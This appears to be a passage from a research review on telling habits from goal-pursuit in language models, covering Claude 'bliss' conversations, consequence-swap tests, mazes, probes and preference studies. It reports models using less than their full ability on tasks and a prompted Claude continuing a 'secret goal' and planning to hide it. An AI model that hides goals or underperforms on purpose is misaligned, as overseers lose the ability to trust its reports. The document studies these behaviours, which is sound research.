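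Recovery from a disturbance can also come from the program around the model. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, inserted other text partway through, and checked which cluster of similar texts the run ended in. The results depended on how much of the history the program kept.

When the model could see only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved the text out of its original cluster and kept it out in about 36 per cent of runs. When the model could see the full history, the figure was about 50 per cent for 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent for 1,500. In the shorter-memory runs, the text returned to its original cluster partly because the program had usually deleted the insertion before the end, so the model could no longer see it.

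Kaplanski also ran the same prompt twice with no insertion, and the two runs ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. Chance therefore explains some of the apparent escapes in any such experiment. The same problem applies to the Claude conversations and Janus's edited replies, where nobody reported how often undisturbed text would have ended differently if rerun.

### Whether pull on a partner shows a goal

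An agent that wanted a conversation to reach a certain state would try to bring its partner along, so Claude Haiku's influence on other models might seem to be better evidence than convergence. The warmth rule can be extended to test this. Suppose model A has a habit of warmth and gives its partner's last message a weight of 0.8, while model B has a habit of coldness and gives its partner's last message a weight of 0.9:

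A's warmth = 0.8 × B's warmth + 0.2

B's warmth = 0.9 × A's warmth

Two copies of A talking to each other end at 1, and two copies of B end at 0. When A and B talk to each other, A settles at 0.71 and B at 0.64, so A has moved 0.29 of the way towards B, and B has moved 0.64 of the way towards A. These values happen to be close to the averages for Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano, although Ko and Geiping averaged each model over its own set of partners.

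A small difference in how much each model copies its partner is enough to produce a large difference in how strongly each pulls the other toward its own habits. Model A isn't trying to influence model B, and it would follow the same rule with any partner. Unequal pull shows which model's habits change less in response to its partner.

A model that changed its approach to suit its partner, for example by arguing harder with one that resisted, would be more suggestive of a goal. Ko and Geiping did not test for this, but their measurements of opinion give little sign of it. They had the models fill in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral answers whether they were assigned to support or oppose the statement, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout.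 Models intent on persuading their partners would probably not give up their own side so easily, though a model honestly weighing the arguments might.

### A character following its script

Amplification explains how a small bias grows, but not where it came from. Alexander thinks a chat model simulates a character, and that training it to have some traits also gives it others that usually go with them. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. In human writing, a character like that is often "kind of a hippie", and two such characters talking to each other may well end up discussing consciousness.

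This explanation fits the content of the conversations better than a rule about warmth alone does. It also explains why conversations between models from different developers end differently, since developers train different characters. It explains less well why Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview hardly discuss consciousness, unless their characters changed a lot between versions.

A character can have goals the way a detective in a novel wants to catch the murderer. A model that writes the detective well will produce text that leads towards an arrest, because that is how such stories go. Whether the model also has a goal depends on how far the character extends across the model's behaviour. Fish suggests asking how stable a character is and how well it predicts what the system will do, including actions beyond writing text. If a stable character predicts those actions, he thinks the system is doing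 something more sophisticated than simple simulation, and that such characters may plausibly be agents.

By that standard, the bliss conversations are weak evidence of an agent. The character's interest in spirituality predicts how an idle conversation will go, but the system card shows no sign that Opus 4 acts to bring such conversations about.

### Calling a state joyful and steering towards it

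The remaining possibility is that the model likes the state and heads for it on purpose. The post on three explanations rates this as less likely than an effect of conversational dynamics, but more likely than a breakdown caused by identical copies confusing their identities or running out of memory. On the preference view, a model normally satisfies its preferences by helping users, and bliss might be the best alternative when no user is present.

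A reader of the post argued that Anthropic had already nearly proved the preference view. Its researchers had shown transcripts of the conversations to Opus 4 and asked it to interpret them. Opus 4 described them as positive, joyous states, if it had any experience at all, and concluded that the interactions should continue.

The post's author replied that describing a state as joyous is different from wanting the conversation to reach it and steering towards it. Someone could easily write many other conversations that Claude would also describe as joyous, but Claude never drifts into most of them. A description made afterwards shows how the model talks about a finished transcript. Evidence of steering has to come from the messages the model chooses along the way. A model steering towards bliss would pick a reply because it leads there later, and would pick a different reply if that one led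 there instead.

If we added an instruction to the warmth rule to print "this is wonderful" whenever the warmth exceeds 0.9, the program would print this praise in its final state every time, but the praise would have no effect on how it got there. Opus 4 also expressed surprise at the transcripts, which we would not expect from a model that had been steering towards that result. But this is weak evidence in either direction, since a model may know very little about the causes of its own behaviour.

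The author also doubted that Claude would choose bliss. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's preferences between tasks, one of the highest-rated tasks was writing a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas. If two instances were free to do what they most preferred, why didn't they write the guide? Defenders of the preference view can answer that the guide would help nobody with no user there to read it. Opus 4 also tended to prefer tasks with a free choice of what to do, which the conversations offered.

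A better clue comes from a version of the experiment in which the instances could end the conversation at any time. They usually did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence. Under the warmth rule, a conversation is only about halfway to its final state by turn 7.

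If Opus 4 had been steering towards bliss, we would expect it to stay until it got there. It might have left early because it didn't foresee where the conversation was heading, or because it cared more about a polite ending. Either way, the most extreme part of the pattern seems to depend on the models being unable to leave. Once both have said goodbye, each must still answer the other's last message, and they have little left to send except a folded-hands emoji or a blank line.

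## Tests that tell a habit from the pursuit of an outcome

When two copies of Opus 4 could end their conversation, they usually did so before reaching the bliss state. Because that experiment changed what the models could do, it was more informative than many more transcripts of conversations they couldn't end. To test whether a model selects its outputs for their effects, researchers have to change those effects, or make the result harder to reach, and see whether the outputs change to match.

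### Four hypotheses about a favourite output

A model that nearly always ends its stories with a wedding may be a collapsed predictor with a habit of writing weddings. Alternatively, a reward may have trained it to favor any story that contains a wedding, regardless of how the story gets there.

The model may also be imitating a character with goals. If it writes as a wedding planner looking for customers, it will bring up weddings because the planner would. Finally, the model's policy (the rule that determines the next token from the text so far) may itself pursue an outcome, such as pleasing the reader, whatever character the model is playing.

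| Hypothesis | Consequences swapped | Usual route blocked | Favourite carries a price | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed predictor | Keeps the favourite | Writes whatever is next most likely | Ignores the price | Often loses the favourite |
| Model tilted by reward | Keeps the favourite | Reaches similar text by another likely route | Ignores the price | Favours text like the text that scored well |
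| Imitated character | Switches if the character would | Tries what the character would try | Pays what the character would pay | Changes when the character changes |
| Outcome-seeking policy | Switches to the answer that now brings the outcome | Finds another route to the outcome | Pays up to a limit | Pursues the same outcome as any character |

Swapping the consequences can show that a model responds to outcomes, but a model imitating a character may respond to them just as well as one with an outcome-seeking policy. Telling the two apart also requires changing the character.

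All these predictions assume that the model understands the change. A model that keeps choosing its favourite after a swap may have misread the instructions. Experimenters can also mistake habits for the pursuit of an outcome. If training included every swap they try, a model could pass the test with a large collection of learned responses, so swaps with unfamiliar consequences provide better evidence.

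### Keeping the number or keeping the consequence

A simple version of the test uses favourite numbers. Suppose a prompt asks for a number from 1 to 30 and lists what each reply will do. One number sends a donation to a children's hospital and the other 29 do nothing. The prompt doesn't ask the model to cause the donation.

If the model's favourite number is 17 and answering 17 triggers the donation, we can't tell whether it answers 17 out of habit or to bring about the donation. We then attach the donation to 8 instead. The model should still answer 17 if it is acting out of habit, but switch to 8 if it is pursuing the donation.

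One switch could be an accident, so we attach the donation to a random number on each of 300 runs. If the model's choice doesn't depend on the consequences, the probability that it picks the donating number is

Σ p(i) × 1/30 = 1/30

because the probabilities p(i) add up to 1. We would expect about 10 donations in 300 runs from a model that chooses evenly, and also from one that always answers 17. Entropy makes no difference to the result. A model that always seeks the donation would bring about 300, and one that seeks it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise answers 17 would bring about 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 10 = 126.

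A high count could still come from copying, since the donating number stands out in the prompt. To check this, we can replace the donation in half the runs with an outcome nobody has reason to want, such as a blinking lamp. If the model picks the lamp's number just as often, it is probably picking whichever number stands out.

Another useful control, described by Kenton and colleagues, is to cut the link between a choice and its effect. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese stops adapting to changes in the ice. In our example, the prompt would say that the program is unplugged and no reply will have any effect. A model that had been choosing numbers to cause the donation now has no reason to change its number when the donation moves to a different place on the list. If the model still does so, it is responding to the word "donation".

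The same method can separate outcomes a model pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means to something else. Suppose each donation normally produces a thank-you note, and we tell the model that the hospital has stopped sending notes. If the model still chooses whichever action leads to the donation, the note isn't its only reason for pursuing the donation.

The model has to know about each change. If we secretly rewire the program, even a model that cares only about the donation will keep giving the old number. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents also assumes that an agent always makes the best choice and never switches between equally good options without a reason. Language models don't reliably meet either assumption, so we need many runs and a comparison with the lamp.

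### Hidden agents and predicted characters

Even a model that followed the donation perfectly might be imitating a charitable character. A commenter raised this problem in an online discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which had proposed some markers of agent-like behaviour. The commenter doubted all of them, because predicting what an agent would say is different from being an agent, and argued that a language model that was secretly an agent would deviate from prediction in ways that systematically steered towards some goal. Writing "I want money" is poor evidence of such steering, especially when a good predictor would write the same words and writing them doesn't make getting money more likely.

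The reply conceded most of this. The markers mostly test how agentic the thing a model predicts is, not whether the model is a predictor. This matters because a model that simulates a malign agent could be dangerous even if the model has no goals of its own. The reply also maintained that comparing the markers across different kinds of training gives useful evidence.

The two sides were discussing different hypotheses. Deviation from prediction would be evidence of an outcome-seeking policy, while the markers are evidence about an imitated character. But deviation is hard to measure in a tuned model, because all tuning moves a model away from predicting ordinary text. Suppose people recommend one brand in 20 per cent of product reviews and a model does so in 35 per cent. Biased training data could easily explain the difference. If the excess appeared only when the model was told that a customer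 would read the review, and disappeared when it was told that nobody would, the model would look much more like it was pursuing an outcome.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a newer form of this disagreement in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the system behaves. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. On one view, the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and any goals belong to the Assistant.

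Marks and colleagues also give an example of how a stated goal can be weak evidence of a real one. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reply themselves, as private reasoning about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this secret. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded such a goal. The network more likely completed the sentence with a goal that suits an AI character.

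*What secret goals does Claude think it has?* describes a repeat of this test with 100 completions from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, of which only 13 per cent had a paperclip theme. A model with one lasting secret goal that it revealed when prompted should have named that goal nearly every time, so the result rules out paperclips as such a goal. A model hiding its real goal might also make up a different one each time, which is another reason to test models' behaviour.

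### The untested prediction about section breaks

In Conjecture's 2022 post, Janus suggested that the wedding model's section break might be a way of gaining options, because a new story is free of the old one's characters and plot. If so, the model should insert more breaks when the prompt offers no short and plausible way to reach a wedding. Janus also expected further optimisation to produce more breaks, and other over-optimised models to behave similarly. No one has properly tested these predictions.

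We would also expect a model tilted by reward to insert more breaks. Suppose the reward multiplies the probability of every story that reaches a wedding by 10,000 before rescaling. The base model has a fair chance of reaching a wedding smoothly in an easy story, such as one about a couple on holiday, but almost no chance in a hard one, such as a report from a sinking submarine.

| Continuation | Easy story, base model | Easy story, tilted | Hard story, base model | Hard story, tilted |
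|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth route to a wedding | 1% | 90% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Section break, then a wedding | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| No wedding | 98.9% | 1% | 99.9% | 9% |

The base model gives the section break the same probability in both stories. After reward tilting, its share is 9 per cent in one story and 90 per cent in the other, because the smooth route has nearly vanished in the second. If Janus's prediction came true, it would be evidence against a fixed habit of inserting breaks at the same rate everywhere, but it would not distinguish reward tilting from a policy that seeks an outcome.

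The difference between the two is also smaller than it first seems. In an exactly tilted model, the probability of the next token is proportional to

b(token) × average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's continuations from that token

so each token gets extra weight for where the text is likely to go. A network that got these probabilities right on unfamiliar prompts would behave as if it were looking ahead to the wedding. It might do this by real lookahead, or by a learned rule that a strange story calls for a section break.

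The wedding is part of the output, so to test whether a model is pursuing an outcome, we would have to separate weddings from whatever they might achieve. For example, the prompt could say that the story is for readers who hate weddings. A model that merely tends to write about weddings would probably still do so, while a model trying to please its readers should stop, provided it understood the prompt.

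### Towers built with less than full effort

It is easier to test whether a model pursues a goal it has been given. Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability a model uses for a task. Their score, described earlier, is 0 for random behaviour and 1 for a model that does as well as its abilities allow.

One set of tests used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

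Repeated measurement makes mistakes much less likely. Suppose two blocks are 8.0 and 8.5 cm tall. After one measurement of each, the shorter block looks taller about 33 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each makes the typical error a quarter as large, and the shorter block then looks taller only about 4 per cent of the time.

Everitt and colleagues measured a model's ability by giving it the smaller task of estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made estimation errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the tallest estimates. If towers averaged 15 cm with random choice, 18 cm in the simulation and 17.1 cm when the model actually built them, its score would be (17.1 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.7.

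In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it had to build the towers step by step, with a 20 per cent chance that a random action would replace the one it chose and a 20 per cent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined tower-building with noisy measurements.

Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic used less than their full ability on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out what to build.

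Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a mostly similar order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests a fairly general trait, though all the tasks involved blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of its estimated ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

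The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A model may score low because it doesn't connect careful measurement with a better tower, or because it has a habit of measuring once and moving on. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, which would compete with the goal in the prompt.

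Habit can also look like persistence. When the task was only to estimate a height, some weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement. They would seem determined if judged by how many measurements they took, but the researchers acknowledge that this count can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour. They reported medians to limit the effect of these loops.

### A model in a maze

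Arghal and colleagues tested whether a model would find a new route when the old one no longer worked. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made 10 attempts on each of 10 random grids for every combination of size and wall density.

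On open floors, all of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with about 67 per cent in the densest mazes. The entropy of its moves rose with grid size and the number of walls, although the instructed goal never changed. Anyone who treated low entropy as a sign of a goal would have concluded that the model's goal of reaching the square was weaker when there were more walls.

The rise in entropy is more striking because an ideal agent's entropy would fall. When the goal on an open floor lies diagonally from the agent, two moves are equally good, and choosing evenly between them gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. A maze without loops has only one correct move at each square, so the ideal entropy is zero. The model's extra entropy therefore came from uncertainty or mistakes, not from a wider choice of good moves.

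The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance. A habit of moving right and down would have failed on many of the changed maps. The model's moves changed when the route changed, so it meets the definition of goal-directed with respect to the square named in its prompt. A stricter test, closer to reversing the mouse's ice, would also change the controls, for example by saying that UP now moves the model down.

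In another grid, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model showed both a habit and pursuit of the prompt's goal in the same run, and the habit interfered with the pursuit.

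The model also had a choice of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs when there was a key and 76 per cent when there wasn't, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the probes found

A wrong move can come from a wrong belief about the map. To look for these beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It often spread the positions of the model and the goal over several neighbouring squares, but its top predictions for them were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

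Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that imperfect beliefs explain many apparent failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

This is plausible, but the figure should be compared with chance. Where two of the four possible moves lead towards a goal, a random move will often count as correct even if the decoded map is wrong. Across the grid sizes, the model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded one (87 per cent compared with 83 per cent). The researchers suggest that choosing a single position for a blurred goal lost some information, and the match improved when they allowed several candidate positions.

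Other probes were used to look for plans. A probe could predict the next move 66 per cent of the time from the model's activity just after reasoning, compared with 42 per cent from its activity before reasoning. Five moves in a row were easier to predict from the activity before reasoning, but even then the probe got all five right only 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time.

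As with planned rhymes, finding this information doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced it in every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it gave its move. They describe the causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour as an open problem.

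### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

A model that moves to a square when asked can pursue an outcome, but the request supplied the goal. If a model's favourite outputs are evidence of goals, those would be goals it has without being asked, and Everitt and colleagues state that their experiments did not measure such goals. To look for them, experimenters have to make an outcome available without asking the model to pursue it.

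Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with writing tasks in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking, which predicted an average of 94 per cent of its further choices.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and swapped an outcome the model had ranked high for one it had ranked low. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. For comparison, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

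| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often its text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A preferred outcome made no clear difference to the quality of the models' work, even though there was plenty of room for improvement, since pleas to try hard raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A larger gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake.

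This is good evidence that these models were not trying to bring about the outcomes they had ranked highly, at least not by writing better. They responded to outcomes when asked to choose one, but not when an outcome depended on how well they did another task. An imitated character could easily prefer some outcomes without working to bring them about. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

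When the outcome was harmful, however, the text about consequences did change the quality of the work. A model might have written badly to stop the harmful cause from winning. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing could be a trained reaction to harmful text. Another swap could separate these explanations. If the sponsor would fund the harmful cause only when the entry *lost*, a model trying to prevent harm should write better than usual, while a model reacting to the text should still write worse.

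In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attached a penalty to pursuing what they call conversational attractors, topics that a model says it likes or keeps returning to. They found each model's topics by asking Claude models 300 times what they would like to talk about. They then built a virtual house with four rooms of letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or insults.

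The model first toured the house and could then go wherever it liked. The program shuffled the contents of the rooms for each session, so a model that entered room 2 out of habit would find different letters each time. Only a model that took account of the rooms' contents could keep finding its favourite topics. In later sessions, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the choices.

The paper reports reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their behavior, though stronger for some models and conditions than for others. This is better evidence of a goal than repetition in a chat, since the model had to find the topic. But the reward for entering a room was a chance to write about the room's topic, which is barely an outcome beyond the text. A model imitating a character who loves philosophy would also look for the philosophy letters.

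Prices can also show how strong a preference is. If a model takes its favourite option half the time at a certain price, the option is worth about that much to it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers models' willingness to pay from their choices. A collapsed predictor might keep choosing its favourite at any price, while a system that weighed outcomes should stop once the price is high enough.

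A model's answers to questions about money may poorly predict its choices involving money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used them to predict choices in games. The paper used only the final round of each game, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves.

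Models can also be narrow in the goals they choose. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pick their own goals in a learning task designed for people. The people explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved much alike.

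A model might well stick to one solution because it has a strong goal of its own, or because it repeats whatever has just worked. To tell which, experimenters could make the solution stop working partway through, or make another goal more valuable, and see how soon the model changes its behavior.

### Whether the results depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard would object even to a full set of such tests, because they deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. In their view, a measurement shows how well the researchers' model fits the system, not a property the system has by itself.

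They also don't expect that looking inside a system will settle whether it is pursuing a goal. Two systems could pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A mouse could also learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and then nothing inside it would represent cheese. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier that tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance.

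This experiment is weaker than the philosophical argument. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so raw weights are a poor place to look for goals. Arghal and colleagues had some success reading a network's activity while it worked on a problem, but locating a goal square in that activity is far from showing that the network is trying to reach it.

A test can have an objective result even if nobody can give the goal a single correct name. If we move the donation from number to number at random, the model will pick the number with the donation either about 10 times in 300 or far more often, and every observer will get the same count. Observers may still disagree over whether a model that follows the donation wants to help children, support hospitals or see money change hands. Offering those outcomes separately would reduce the disagreement but never settle it completely.

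This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide which changes to make and which differences matter. But we often only need to answer a specific practical question, such as whether a model will protect the outcome it prefers when its user wants something else. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to watch systems act in realistic simulations, where researchers could also swap consequences and block routes. For example, researchers could give the mouse in Rajcic and Søgaard's example a choice between white cheese and a yellow brick.
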